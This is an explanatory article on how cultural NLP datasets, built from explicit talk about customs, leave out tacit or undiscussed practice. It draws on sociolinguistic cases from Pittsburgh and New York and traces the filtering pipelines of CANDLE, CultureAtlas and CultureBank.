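# How reliance on explicit talk about culture leaves tacit practice out of language-model data

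## Cultural practice, talk about it, and the data behind language models

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large amount of it. Most of what a model learns about how people greet each other, feed their guests or turn down an invitation therefore comes from what people have written. Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. Researchers in cultural NLP want language models to work well for people of many cultures, so they collect statements about customs, norms and beliefs to train or test the models.

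Many of the statements come from passages where someone describes or judges a custom. But people describe only some of what they do, and Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argued in *Culture is Not Trivia* that datasets built this way necessarily leave out what people know but do not discuss. The example of a soft drink can introduce most of the concepts needed to assess this argument.

### Using a word and discussing it

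Many people in the American Midwest call a sweet fizzy drink "pop". Northeasterners tend to say "soda", and many Southerners say "coke" whatever the brand. A shopper in Detroit who writes "milk, eggs, pop" on a list is following this habit, while someone who writes "Midwesterners say pop" is making a claim about it, and such claims can be wrong, out of date or too sweeping.

The generalization "Midwesterners say pop" is a bit too sweeping because it leaves out those who say "soda". The Pop vs Soda Page, a web survey by the cartographer Alan McConchie, asked people for their generic word for a soft drink and the zip code of their home town. According to Michigan Public's *Is saying pop passé?* (2025), about 64 percent of the respondents who grew up in Michigan chose "pop" and about 34 percent chose "soda". The respondents volunteered, so the figures are rough, but a large sample of Michigan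 shopping lists would presumably include many with the word "soda".

Linguists call talk like "Midwesterners say pop" metapragmatic discussion. Pragmatics is the study of what people do with language in particular situations, and metapragmatic discussion is talk about how people speak or behave and what it means. People can use a word and discuss it in the same sentence. A man who works for the maker of Towne Club, a Detroit soft drink brand, told Michigan Public that when people in Florida praise his "soda", he answers, "No, it's pop." The brand's old stores had "pop shop" on the front, which uses the word without discussing it. The first recorded use of the word is an explanation of it, in an 1812 letter by the poet Robert Southey, who wrote that the drink was "called pop because pop goes the cork when it is drawn".

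Linguists would also call the word on the shopping list an index, a sign that points to something in its context, as an accent points to where a speaker comes from. As long as "pop" merely goes with being from the Midwest, it is a first-order index. It becomes a higher-order index when people notice the link and give it a meaning of its own. The linguist Anne Curzan, who grew up in Maryland and moved to Michigan, still has trouble saying "pop" with a straight face because the word has taken on associations for her that have nothing to do with the drink. By that stage, Americans who say "soda" also know the idea that Midwesterners say "pop", and Zhou and colleagues note that this idea is a piece of cultural knowledge in its own right.

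Tacit practice is conduct guided by knowledge that people use without stating it. In *"Cultural" Concepts and the Language-Culture Nexus*, the linguistic anthropologist Silverstein (2004) analyzes an example, a conversation that a colleague videotaped around 1974 between two graduate students who had never met. The law student keeps asking the social-work student where he "came from" before. Readers who know the culture will recognize that the two are getting to know each other, and the sharper ones, Silverstein thinks, will also notice an attempt at one-upmanship that is going badly. The transcript records the practice, while the explicit talk about it comes from Silverstein.

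Undiscussed practice is a broader term that covers anything members of a group regularly do but seldom or never describe, whether or not they could. The shopper's choice of "pop" may be tacit when writing the list, but it does not qualify as undiscussed because Midwesterners talk about the word and, unlike most habits, it has its own survey.

### Customs that are not ways of speaking

Scholars associate the term "metapragmatics" mainly with Silverstein. In the strict sense, it is the study of talk about language use, so "It's rude to interrupt" is a metapragmatic remark, but "It's rude to start eating before your host" is not, because eating is not speech. Writers on cultural datasets use the term more broadly to include both kinds of remark, because their datasets cover food, etiquette and belief as much as language.

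Saying that text "contains" a practice is convenient and mostly harmless, but it hides a difference between ways of speaking and customs such as taking off one's shoes at the door. A way of speaking can end up in text just because people write that way, while the shoe custom gets there only if somebody explains it ("in our family we never wear shoes indoors") or mentions it in passing, as a novelist might: "She left her shoes by the door and went to find her aunt." A reader can pick up the custom from the novelist's sentence even though the sentence doesn't comment on it. For customs of this kind, text "contains the practice" when it shows people following the custom or taking it for granted.

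### Why a practice may be absent from text

People leave out what they expect their readers to know. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that "people murder" is a likelier phrase in text than "people breathe", even though breathing is more common. NLP researchers use the term reporting bias for this difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Kamath and colleagues apply it to photo captions. Someone posting a picture writes "at the game today!" and does not add that 37 people are standing behind a field. They estimate that only about 0.1 percent of captions in LAION, a huge web collection of captioned images, express one of the spatial relations they looked for, such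 as one thing being to the left of another. A custom that everyone in town follows is likely to go unmentioned for much the same reason.

A model may be able to learn a fact even when writers leave it unstated. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) examined the typical colors of objects, which writers tend to mention less than unusual colors. Large models of the time, such as GPT-3, came much closer to human judgments than smaller models did.

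Some practices are hard to put into words. Zuckerman and Enfield (2023) observe in *The limits of thematization* that people can easily explain nouns like "eel" or "crossbow" but struggle to describe how they move their mouths to make a sound, or how their intonation changes with the listener, even though they do both all day. Silverstein had earlier studied the same difficulty as "limits of awareness". Such practices can still be described, as when a phonetician writes down what the tongue is doing.

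Other practices may be impossible to put fully into words. The sociologist Harry Collins, the main defender of this idea, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only for incidental reasons, such as the knower keeping a secret or not realizing what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, as in riding a bicycle, and Collins thinks science could in principle spell it out. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to the group, and nobody can spell it out "as far as we can foresee". In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Similarly, a martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but everyone in the sport would know that this was not an acceptable move.

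Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, disputes that tacit knowledge can be collective. He objects that Collins treats evidence of people interacting as evidence that a collective knows something. If Turner is right, a practice may still be hard to describe, but not because it belongs to a group, and researchers would have to look for the reason case by case.

Finally, people may discuss a practice freely in places where no dataset builder has looked. Zuckerman and Enfield report that villagers in one part of central Laos often talk about the structure of their several languages, but they do so in conversation. Other talk is behind a login. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by format in *Organize the Web* and needed a category for pages with incomplete text, including those cut off by a paywall or a login and those that mainly accompany a video.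 Such material is explicit, and so are many secrets, which insiders may discuss at length among themselves even though Collins counts them as relational tacit knowledge.

A custom can be missing for several of these reasons at once, and Collins stresses that his three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together. Identifying the obstacles still matters because the remedies differ. An interviewer can learn about an obvious custom by asking about it. If people discuss a custom only over dinner, a researcher would need to record the conversation or join it. If Collins is right about collective knowledge, no questionnaire will capture all of it.

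### What goes into a model, and what tests it

Developers train a language model in two main stages, and researchers add their own datasets and tests. For each kind of data, the question is whether it contains a cultural practice, talk about the practice, or both.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a very large body of text, most of it from the web. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mix of about 6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for the open model of that name. Wettig and colleagues trained classifiers to sort 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and 24 formats. The formats include personal blogs, comment sections, product reviews, short stories, recipes and encyclopedia articles. Such text contains both cultural practice and talk about it. For example, a blogger who mentions grabbing a pop from the fridge is using a regional word, while commenters who argue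 about the word are talking about that usage. The categories do not separate the two, so they give no estimate of how much of each there is.

Developers often keep only the pages that a quality filter scores highly. Wettig and colleagues found that one popular filter, which rates pages for educational value, tends to select similar kinds of pages to those in a data mix designed to do well on an exam-style test. That mix gives extra weight to academic writing and question-and-answer forums. Such a filter probably keeps more explanation and less of ordinary life, but Wettig and colleagues did not test this.

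Pretraining can now also include images and audio. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports continuing to train an open model on text, images and audio together. A recording can capture a practice that nobody wrote down, such as a tone of voice.

Post-training follows and uses far less data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage and 45 billion, less than 1 percent as many, in post-training. The stages of post-training vary between models. For the earlier OLMo 2, *Represented but misread* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference optimization (learning from comparisons which of two answers is better) and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. For the predecessor of Apertus 1.5, *Apertus* (2025) lists about 4.2 million post-training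 examples. Roughly 300,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, and show how people actually ask for things. Much of the rest is mathematics, code and question answering. Swiss-German dialects contribute 6,179 examples.

Whether post-training contains practice depends a good deal on how developers tell the model what a good answer is. A person can pick the politer of two replies by feel, but developers who write a rubric or a "constitution" of principles have to put that feel for politeness into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* that developers now rely mainly on written criteria and automatic checks, and they tried to measure what this leaves out. They gathered 317 million human judgments (votes, prizes, acceptances and rejections) on 2.8 million texts in seven fields,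 from mathematics to humor. They compared models that could use only explicit criteria with models that also learned directly from the texts and judgments. The second group predicted the judgments better in every field, and the gap tended to widen as more people took part.

Spangher and colleagues decline to call this gap tacit knowledge because they have ruled out only some of the other explanations for it. The judges were also editors, reviewers and online voters rather than people assessing everyday customs such as table manners. The gap is still decent evidence that a collection of judgments can contain information that a list of criteria leaves out.

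Collections of cultural statements come in two main forms, mined and elicited. Researchers extract mined datasets automatically from existing text. Zhou and colleagues say the entries generally amount to "in this cultural group, this belief is widely accepted", which is talk about practice almost by definition. For elicited datasets, researchers ask people to write or judge items about their own culture. The Pop vs Soda Page is a very simple example. A respondent who types "pop" is reporting a personal habit, which is closer to the practice than a generalization about Midwesterners is. But the respondent is still answering a question about words, and people can misreport what they do.

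Anthropologists distinguish thin description, the outsider's "people of type X do Y", from thick description, which adds the actors' own explanations of what they are doing and why. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) bring this distinction into cultural NLP in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*. Thick description is usually better, but an insider's explanation is still talk about the practice, and it can leave out whatever insiders find too obvious to explain.

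Cultural benchmarks are fixed sets of test items that researchers use to score a model's cultural knowledge or behavior. Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. Instead, each paper's choice of dataset implied a definition, such as food in one paper and values or etiquette in another. Almost all of the papers judged a model only by its answers, which it either chose from fixed options or wrote freely.

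A question about what Midwesterners call a fizzy drink tests whether a model knows what people say about Midwesterners, while a request for a shopping list for a user from Detroit tests something closer to the practice. A model could pass either test and fail the other. Some recent benchmarks take the second approach. *VakyArth* (2026) gives models utterances in Indian languages to interpret, including a Punjabi speaker's remark that once his daughter is married he will bathe in the Ganges. The remark expresses relief at having fulfilled a great parental duty, but all four models tested interpreted it as a travel plan. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) examines whether a model uses the units and time expressions that suit a user's culture when the user has given only cues to that culture.

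## The argument that datasets built from cultural talk record stereotypes

Zhou and colleagues direct their argument at one line of work in cultural NLP, in which researchers mine social media and other websites for facts about particular groups. Many of those researchers warn that some stereotypes may have slipped into their data. Zhou and colleagues answer that such datasets contain nothing else, at least if "stereotype" has the technical meaning that the sociolinguist William Labov gave it. The argument runs as follows:

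1. An entry in a mined dataset has the form "in group G, belief B is widely accepted".
2. Such an entry links a belief to a group, so the whole dataset amounts to a map of which beliefs point to which groups.
3. Such links may be first-order or higher-order, depending on whether people have noticed them and given them a meaning.
4. Somebody has to notice a link before writing about it, so mined statements come from the links that people have noticed and talk about.
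5. Labov's word for a form that people openly comment on is "stereotype". Mined datasets therefore consist of stereotypes.
6. Stereotypes are evidence mainly about the people who hold them. A post about culture shock records how a country looked to the traveler who wrote it, and is only incidentally a source on the country.
7. Whatever nobody comments on cannot become an entry, however common it is. Datasets of this kind exclude it "by construction".

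Zhou and colleagues leave the fourth step unstated, but it is hard to dispute.

The way entries are written can make it unclear whose belief they record. Zhou and colleagues fill in the template twice for the soft drink, once to say that people in the Midwest accept that the word for a fizzy drink is "pop", and once to say that people in the United States accept that Midwesterners say "pop". A Bostonian's post about a trip to Ohio is evidence only of what other Americans think about Midwesterners, but a dataset builder may well file it under "Midwest", as if Midwesterners had reported it.

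### Labov's categories and Silverstein's orders

Labov sorted features of speech by how people respond to them. An indicator is a feature that some social groups use more than others without anyone attaching a meaning to it. A marker also differs between groups, but speakers vary it with the situation because people have begun to respond to it. In New York in the 1960s, for example, Labov studied speakers who pronounced the first sound of "thing" as a *t*. Eckert (2012) explains in *Three Waves of Variation Study* that such pronunciations were rarer higher up the class scale, and that individual speakers used them less when speaking carefully. A stereotype is a feature that people openly talk about, such as the New York vowel in "coffee", which is spelled "cawfee" on cups.

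Silverstein recast these categories as "orders of indexicality". At the first order, an outsider with a tape recorder could detect the link between a form and a group even if nobody in the group had noticed it. At the second order, people have noticed the link, perhaps unconsciously, and use it to size up others or to adjust how they themselves come across. People can notice and interpret that behavior too, so Silverstein wrote of an order *n* that can always give rise to an order *n* + 1.

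Eckert's example is Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, where a vowel that had simply identified speakers as islanders came to suggest a particular kind of islander. Tourism was threatening the fishing community's control of the local economy, and families in that community led a revival of the old pronunciation.

Becker explains in *Indexing Coffee Talkers* that Silverstein matched Labov's indicators to the first order, markers to the second and stereotypes to the third. Becker adds that the boundaries are fluid and that older and newer meanings of the same form can compete.

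Zhou and colleagues go straight from higher-order links to stereotypes, skipping Labov's markers. This omission matters because people can respond to a form without being able to discuss it, as the linguist Johnstone (2007) points out in */aw/ Goes Dahntahn*. Someone might soften an accent for a job interview without knowing which vowels changed. A dataset mined from cultural talk would therefore miss both the habits nobody has noticed and the social meanings that people act on every day but never put into words.

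### How a Pittsburgh vowel became "Pittsburghese"

Johnstone's history of speech in Pittsburgh follows one feature through all three orders. Many Pittsburghers pronounce the vowel of "down" and "house" without the usual glide at the end, so "downtown" sounds like "dahntahn". According to a PBS account of the dialect, western Pennsylvanians born before 1900 do not seem to have used this sound.

In early twentieth-century Pittsburgh, the children of European immigrants picked up local speech from the people around them. Johnstone (2013) writes in *Dialect and identity* that nobody told them any of it was wrong, because even the city's upper class spoke that way. Working-class families could not afford to travel and upper-class families tended to marry locally, so people had no reason to realize that they spoke differently from anyone else. Linguists have since found that working-class men born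 in the area are the most likely to use one local vowel, but for a long time Pittsburghers did not notice this pattern.

The Second World War took Pittsburghers to places where people commented on their speech. Women also moved into jobs where sounding too working-class could be a disadvantage. People began to associate the vowel with class and incorrectness, and those who could vary it might use it less when they were trying to sound educated.

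The link with local identity came later. In the 1960s newspapers printed lists of words and phrases that outsiders noticed, and Johnstone dates the term "Pittsburghese" to 1967. A small dictionary called *How to Speak Like a Pittsburgher* was very popular in 1982. The steel industry collapsed in the same decade, and many of the young people who left the city later went online to exchange the words they remembered. By the time Johnstone was writing, the vowel stood for Pittsburgh, and shops sold coffee mugs with Pittsburghese on them.

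| Labov's term | Order | The vowel in Pittsburgh | Would mined statements include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | First | Goes with local birth, but nobody notices | No, unless an outsider describes it |
| Marker | Second | Sounds working-class or incorrect, and some people avoid it in careful speech | Only if somebody remarks on it |
| Stereotype | Third | Stands for the city in jokes, lists and souvenirs | Yes |

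The table simplifies the variation among Pittsburghers. Johnstone and colleagues interviewed more than 100 of them, and Johnstone describes three whose experience of the vowel differed sharply.

Esther R., born in 1917, used the local vowel every time in her interview. She could not hear the difference between the two pronunciations of "house" in a listening test, had never heard of Pittsburghese, and did not think people in Pittsburgh had an accent.

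Jason E., born in 1987, called the accent ugly and said he did not speak it, but was happy to perform it. He got the vowel wrong four times before Johnstone supplied the right one. But his ordinary speech contained many similar vowels, which Johnstone attributes mostly to talking fast.

Dennis C., born in 1951, used the local vowel 62 percent of the time, but picked the standard pronunciation as the one a Pittsburgher would use. He said the local version "sounds horrible", using the local vowel in "sounds" itself, and decided it must belong to country people in the hills.

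A dataset built only from what these three people said about the vowel would have one correct entry, from Jason, who says he does not talk that way. Esther, who uses the vowel most consistently, would contribute either nothing or the false statement that there is no local accent. Dennis would assign the vowel to the wrong people. Three interviews cannot show how common each type of speaker is, but they do show that the people best able to describe a practice may not be the ones who follow it.

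People who write about a dialect also have their own reasons for mentioning some features and not others. Research that PBS presents on talk about Pittsburgh speech found that people who had moved away favored features that suited their nostalgia or were easy to compare with their new neighbors' speech.

For example, "yinz", a Pittsburgh word for "you" in the plural, has become the emblem of the dialect partly because so many Pittsburghers now live among people who say "y'all", according to Johnstone (2013), in *The History of Yinz and the Outlook for Pittsburghese*. A contributor to an online forum, writing from Georgia, recommended spending a few years among the "y'allers" to appreciate the Pittsburgh word. Statements mined from that forum would be about Pittsburgh, but "yinz" would be prominent in them in good part because Pittsburghers live in places like Georgia. The statements might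 also wrongly describe the word as unique to the Pittsburgh area. Most Pittsburghers believe it is, although people elsewhere in Appalachia use an older form of it, "you'uns".

### Talk that outlives the practice

Zhou and colleagues warn that a higher-order link can persist after the first-order link beneath it has weakened. Their example also comes from Pittsburgh, whose "authentic" residents are supposedly unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sports. This image goes back to the industrial city's working-class immigrants, but many residents now work in health care or higher education. They cite Johnstone's analysis of a T-shirt headed "100% Authentic Pittsburgh". The shirt describes Pittsburghers as warm, generous people who like beer and pierogies and pronounce "town" as "tahn".

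Johnstone reports that fewer and fewer young Pittsburghers use the local dialect in daily life, while short performances of it are becoming more common. These performances also draw on less of the dialect. Older T-shirts listed ten or more words on the front and others on the back, but newer designs tend to play with just one. The dictionary in a 2012 *Yinzer Bible* defines "redd up", which means to tidy, as "to get ready". It also spells the vowel of "dahntahn" four different ways, and Johnstone suspects that the compiler was not sure what it sounded like.

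A dataset mined from recent text would therefore contain many statements about Pittsburghese, even though fewer people now speak it. Early in the twentieth century, more people spoke it but they talked about it less. Dottie X., who was a child in the 1930s, told Johnstone that she "never even heard" the word "yinz" then, although she and everyone around her used it. How much people talk about a practice is a poor guide to how common it is.

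New York provides a second case, with better measurements. Becker analyzed the speech of 64 people who had grown up on the Lower East Side, recorded between 2006 and 2009. The older speakers had the "cawfee" vowel, but it was declining among those born after 1945, reversing the trend Labov had found in the 1960s. Meanwhile, the vowel had become famous, helped by "Coffee Talk", a sketch on the television show *Saturday Night Live* from 1991 to 1994.

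To find out what the vowel now meant to New Yorkers, Becker digitally altered recordings so that the same speaker had either the "cawfee" vowel or a more standard one, and played them to 101 listeners from the city. Listeners were more likely to think a speaker with the "cawfee" vowel was older, a New Yorker, and Irish, Italian or Jewish. They also found her meaner and more aloof.

The interviews showed that white speakers were abandoning the vowel fastest, and that Puerto Rican and Chinese speakers were moving away from it too. African Americans were the only group whose younger members kept it. An entry such as "white New Yorkers say cawfee" would therefore record a stereotype that describes the city's speech less and less accurately.

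Becker suspects that the unflattering image helps push speakers away from the vowel, but accepts that the decline may have started for another reason and made the vowel sound old-fashioned. If the image does drive people away, talk about the vowel is changing how people speak.

### The limitations that researchers report

Zhou and colleagues also surveyed 57 papers on culture in NLP, published from 2022 to 2024, and recorded the limitations that the researchers stated. The most common limitation, acknowledged in 40 percent of the papers, was covering only a small set of cultures. In about 37 percent, researchers expressed doubts about their stand-in for culture, and in 28 percent they specifically said that their categories were too coarse to capture differences within a group. Nationality served as the boundary between cultures in 36 percent of the papers. Researchers also noted in 12 percent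 of the papers that cultures change while datasets stay fixed, and in 14 percent they raised concerns about stereotypes.

The survey sorts these limitations into 24 categories, none of which is about practices that people do not discuss. The closest is "unmarked culture", which covers concerns about supposedly universal attributes or values, and only three of the 57 papers raise it. One would expect this if the field had overlooked the problem, but it is weak evidence. Researchers can list only the limitations they have noticed, so a survey of limitations sections, much like a dataset of customs, leaves out what people do not notice.

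Some researchers see stereotypes as a risk in their data, while others collect them on purpose so that developers can build systems that avoid them. If Zhou and colleagues are right, a good filter can remove offensive statements and perhaps false ones, but removing stereotypes in Labov's sense would empty the dataset.

Many cultural datasets, however, are built from something other than mined statements. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 320 dataset papers in *CultureMINE* and found that researchers draw on four kinds of source, often in combination. They ask people, adapt existing text and images, build on surveys and theories from social science, or generate material by machine. A version of the argument still applies to value surveys, because they also consist of what people say about themselves. It applies much less to datasets about how people use language. To build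 these, researchers often collect interactions between crowdworkers and avoid explicit cultural cues, so the data can contain ways of speaking that the participants never mention.

### How much the argument establishes

People may also follow the practices they discuss. In 2007 Johnstone walked past three supermarket employees on a break. One addressed the other two as "yinz" without any sign of self-consciousness, and another replied, "Yinz. Yes, that's Pittsburgh." Taken alone, the reply is a stereotype in Labov's sense, and it is also accurate. Likewise, most Michigan respondents to the soft-drink survey did choose "pop".

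The claim that mined datasets contain only stereotypes therefore sounds more damning than it is, because in everyday English the word "stereotype" usually implies something false or unfair. The argument does establish that finding a statement in a dataset is not enough to show that people currently behave that way. Someone has to check the statement against behavior, as Becker did with the recordings from the Lower East Side.

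Zhou and colleagues also raise the problem of context. The linguist Elaine Chun found that Asian American high-school students used a "foreign speaker" style of English both to accommodate people such as immigrant parents and to mock someone when among friends. A dataset entry that records only a group and a belief cannot capture this difference. Dataset builders could add a field for the situation, but that would not help with a practice nobody has mentioned.

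The exclusion claim is close to true by definition. If every entry restates something a person said about a custom, a custom nobody talks about cannot have an entry. But the claim holds only if outsiders don't talk about the custom either. Johnstone's paper discusses Esther's vowel, so a dataset mined from linguistics papers could include the vowel even though Esther never noticed it. The claim also assumes that the dataset builders only restate comments. If they read a novel in which a woman leaves her shoes by the door, infer the custom and write an entry about it, they have recorded a practice the novelist never commented on.

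The raw text used in pretraining may not have the same gap, since people also write the way they speak. A model may learn who uses "yinz" and when from many messages like "are yinz coming tonight?" Zhou and colleagues do not claim that pretraining text has this gap, and they cite Michael Castelle's suggestion that language models are effective learners of systems of signs in general.

Some practices get into writing more easily than others, though. In ordinary spelling, a transcript of Esther's interview would read "house" whichever way she pronounced it. The vowel appears in text only when somebody writes "hahs", and people who do that are usually commenting on the accent or performing it. Ordinary text therefore leaves out unselfconscious use of the vowel almost as thoroughly as a mined dataset would, but it can include unselfconscious use of "yinz".

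Zhou and colleagues accept that the higher-order links in the datasets they criticize can still be useful, because the meanings of those links depend on the first-order links from which they arose. The claim "Midwesterners say pop" would never have caught on if no Midwesterner had said "pop". They also think that much of the field could aim for localization, adapting a particular product to a particular audience, and leave general cultural competence as a more distant goal.

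Stereotypes are also part of what members of a culture know. Silverstein's *The dialectics of indexical semiosis* describes a two-way relationship, in which talk about social life also influences how people interpret signs such as accents. At a Pittsburgh performance of *The Magic Flute*, Johnstone heard the audience burst out laughing when the bird-man Papageno announced that the "Stillers" (the Steelers, the local football team) were playing "dahntahn". Getting the joke required knowing the stereotype, so Esther might well have missed it even though she had used the vowel all her life.

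## How statements about culture are collected and filtered into datasets

The datasets that Zhou and colleagues describe as containing only stereotypes have published rules, detailed enough for a reader to trace a sentence from its source to the finished collection. CANDLE, presented in *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2022), draws on a crawl of the web. CultureAtlas, presented in *No Culture Left Behind* (Fung, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), draws on Wikipedia. *CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on comments from TikTok and Reddit.

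Other teams asked a language model to write the statements. Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024) built the MANGO collection this way in *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*. Pham, Qu and colleagues (2024) used the same approach for six cultures in *Multi-Cultural Norm Base*.

### Where the builders looked

CANDLE starts with the most text, about 8 billion sentences from C4, a crawl of the English-language web that other researchers had already cleared of duplicates, offensive pages and pages with little on them. Its first step keeps only sentences that name one of 386 groups, mostly countries and other places, plus 14 religions and 100 occupations. This step would remove the Detroit shopper's "milk, eggs, pop" and the novelist's sentence about a woman leaving her shoes by the door, because neither names a group.

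To build their dataset, Fung and colleagues started with Wikipedia's pages on each country's holidays, dining etiquette, marriage customs and similar topics, then followed links up to two steps away. They also translated the main local-language versions of those pages into English. They chose Wikipedia because its editors debate a text until they agree on it. But an encyclopedia consists mostly of explanation, and it covers what its editors find worth explaining. Counted by ethnic and linguistic group, the dataset has 70 entries for the Hittites, who disappeared around 3,000 years ago, and 58 for the Javanese, who number in the tens of millions.

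For the TikTok half of CultureBank, Shi and colleagues collected 34,000 posts with the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock", and 720,000 English comments on them from May 2019 to August 2023. On Reddit, where users seldom add hashtags, they also searched for cultural keywords. They acknowledge that the dataset probably underrepresents mundane customs and those that many cultures share, because people often post when something has surprised or shocked them.

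### What counts as cultural

After collecting the text, the builders had to decide which sentences were about culture. The table follows CANDLE's run for food in 196 countries.

| Requirement or step | What remains | Example of what goes |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 billion sentences | |
| Names a country | 300 million sentences | A shopping list |
| Makes a general claim | 13 million sentences | "I visited Germany to eat currywurst" |
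| Is about food | 769,000 sentences | A general claim about German politics |
| Grouping of similar sentences | 42,000 clusters | Differences in wording |
| Ranking and final rules | 8,800 clusters | Clusters that come from too few websites |

Nguyen and colleagues adapted 27 grammatical rules from an earlier project to find general claims, such as "Germans like their currywurst". The rules are meant to exclude personal experiences, such as a traveler's report of going to Germany to eat the sausage. They also exclude "This restaurant serves German currywurst". The filter therefore keeps talk about the practice but discards traces of the practice itself. It removes 96 percent of the sentences that reach it, though much of what it removes is presumably news and advertising that has little to do with custom.

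CANDLE then sorts sentences by topic. A language model estimates the probability that a sentence implies a statement such as "This text is about food". CANDLE keeps the sentence if the estimate is at least 0.5 and no off-topic label, such as politics or business, scores above 0.3. For countries, the only topics are food, drinks, clothing, rituals and traditions. Even an explicit sentence about how Germans end a phone call does not clearly fit any of these.

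Fung and colleagues used the same language model for CultureAtlas, but asked it to classify each sentence as a "general assertion" or a "specific fact or instance". About 52 percent of the sentences from culturally relevant pages passed as general assertions. Their example of a failure is a sentence about Chinese universities in a 2020 ranking. Little is lost by removing that sentence, but an account of what one family did at one wedding would presumably fail in the same way. After all the filtering, 127,000 of the 907,000 sentences remained.

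CultureBank filters comments in two steps. Shi and colleagues first trained a small classifier on 280 labeled examples to recognize comments about culture. It classified 79 of 100 test examples correctly and kept about 400,000 of the 720,000 TikTok comments. They then gave each remaining comment to Llama 2, an open language model, with instructions to extract any cultural information. The instructions exclude "widespread practices that are not distinctly tied to a specific cultural identity". If a comment neither names nor clearly implies a group, the model must return an empty list.

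CultureBank requires a practice to be distinctive, so it would exclude a custom that many cultures share, even if people discuss it. This goes beyond the exclusions that Zhou and colleagues' argument would predict.

CANDLE applies a milder version of the same preference when it ranks clusters. For each cluster, it divides the number of sentences on the topic by the number that make nearly the same claim about any country, then takes the logarithm. A claim made about many countries therefore scores low on distinctiveness. The final score averages distinctiveness with the claim's frequency, the share of its words that are nouns, and how well it fits the topic. Nguyen and colleagues did this because they worried that ranking by frequency alone would reproduce reporting bias, and because they wanted to avoid empty statements such as "Chinese food is good".

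A comparison with GPT-3 shows what CANDLE leaves out. When Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for sentences about clothing in China, it wrote that people wear coats and scarves in winter and like jeans and T-shirts. CANDLE's top sentences were about red wedding dresses, white at funerals, and the rule in ancient China that only the emperor could wear yellow. Across all topics, human judges found the two sources equally plausible but rated CANDLE's statements as more distinctive (0.89 versus 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 2). CANDLE succeeded by the project's own standard, but GPT-3's sentences are a better guide to what most people in Shanghai wear today.

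### From a story to a record

The remaining sentences must then fit the dataset's format. In CANDLE, an entry consists of a group, a topic and a single sentence, so the rest of the paragraph is lost. CultureAtlas keeps more context because Fung and colleagues rewrite each sentence to make sense alone, adding whatever it needs from earlier in the paragraph. They also fill in fields for region, ethnicity, religion, age, gender, marital status and occupation where the sentence mentions or implies them. According to one entry, married people in southern China typically give red envelopes at New Year to unmarried people, mostly children. A format with only a country and a belief would lose most of this detail.

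CultureBank has 11 fields, including the group, the setting, the people involved and what each of them does. Suppose someone comments under a video about culture shock: "First week in Tokyo I left a tip and the waiter ran down the street to give it back!! I'd already paid at the register by the door, put my cash on the little tray and everything." The record would probably have "Japanese" as the group, "in restaurants" as the setting and "do not accept tips" as the behavior.

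That record leaves out the register by the door and the tray for the money. The writer mentions them only to explain the mistake about the tip, so the extraction loses details of practice that the writer didn't set out to describe. The tray could in principle still reach the dataset, because the extraction model is instructed to write a separate record for each piece of cultural knowledge in a comment. But the model would have to classify the tray as distinctively Japanese, and enough other people would have to mention it too.

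Merging similar records removes further detail. One published CultureBank record describes Americans in France experiencing culture shock and feeling confused by differences in lifestyle, food and social norms. It lists electricity bills and driving habits as examples, but omits what surprised the Americans about the bills.

### Counting how many people said it

To merge records, Shi and colleagues convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, group records with similar numbers into clusters, and have another language model summarize each cluster. They discard clusters with fewer than five records so that each statement has enough evidence. For TikTok, this step reduced about 400,000 items to 13,000 clusters. A standard measure of how cleanly clusters separate, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged only 0.14, so many records probably lay close to the boundary between clusters.

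If the records in a cluster conflict, the summary includes only the dominant opinion, but an agreement score preserves some of the disagreement. The extraction model marks whether each comment agrees with the statement, and the score is the average of those marks. For example, the statement that Australians do not usually tip scores 0.5. The score is an improvement on flat assertions about a whole country, but it mixes the opinions of Australians with those of tourists and anyone else who commented, and it does not measure how often Australians tip.

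CANDLE also clusters similar sentences and summarizes only clusters of at least three. CultureAtlas has no comparable step, since Fung and colleagues rely on Wikipedia's editors to reach agreement.

### Why a common habit can leave no record

A simple product captures the combined effect of writing, extraction and counting:

expected records = occurrences × chance that an occurrence prompts a written statement × chance that extraction keeps the statement

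Suppose a striking custom occurs 1,000,000 times, 1 occurrence in 10,000 prompts somebody to write about it, and extraction keeps half of what people write. The expected number of records is 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 50. Suppose also that an unremarkable habit occurs 100,000,000 times, but only 1 occurrence in 100,000,000 prompts somebody to write about it. If extraction again keeps half, the expected number of records is 0.5. The habit is 100 times as common as the custom but would be expected to leave a hundredth as many records.

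A minimum cluster size of five will then almost certainly remove the habit. If records arise independently and average 0.5 in number, the chance of getting five or more is about 1 in 5,800. Collecting ten times as much text would raise the average to five, and the habit would pass slightly more than half the time. More data helps, but capturing habits that people mention this rarely takes a great deal of it.

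The example gives both practices the same chance of being kept during extraction. Under CultureBank's instructions, an unremarkable habit would probably be kept less often than a striking custom, so the example probably understates the habit's disadvantage.

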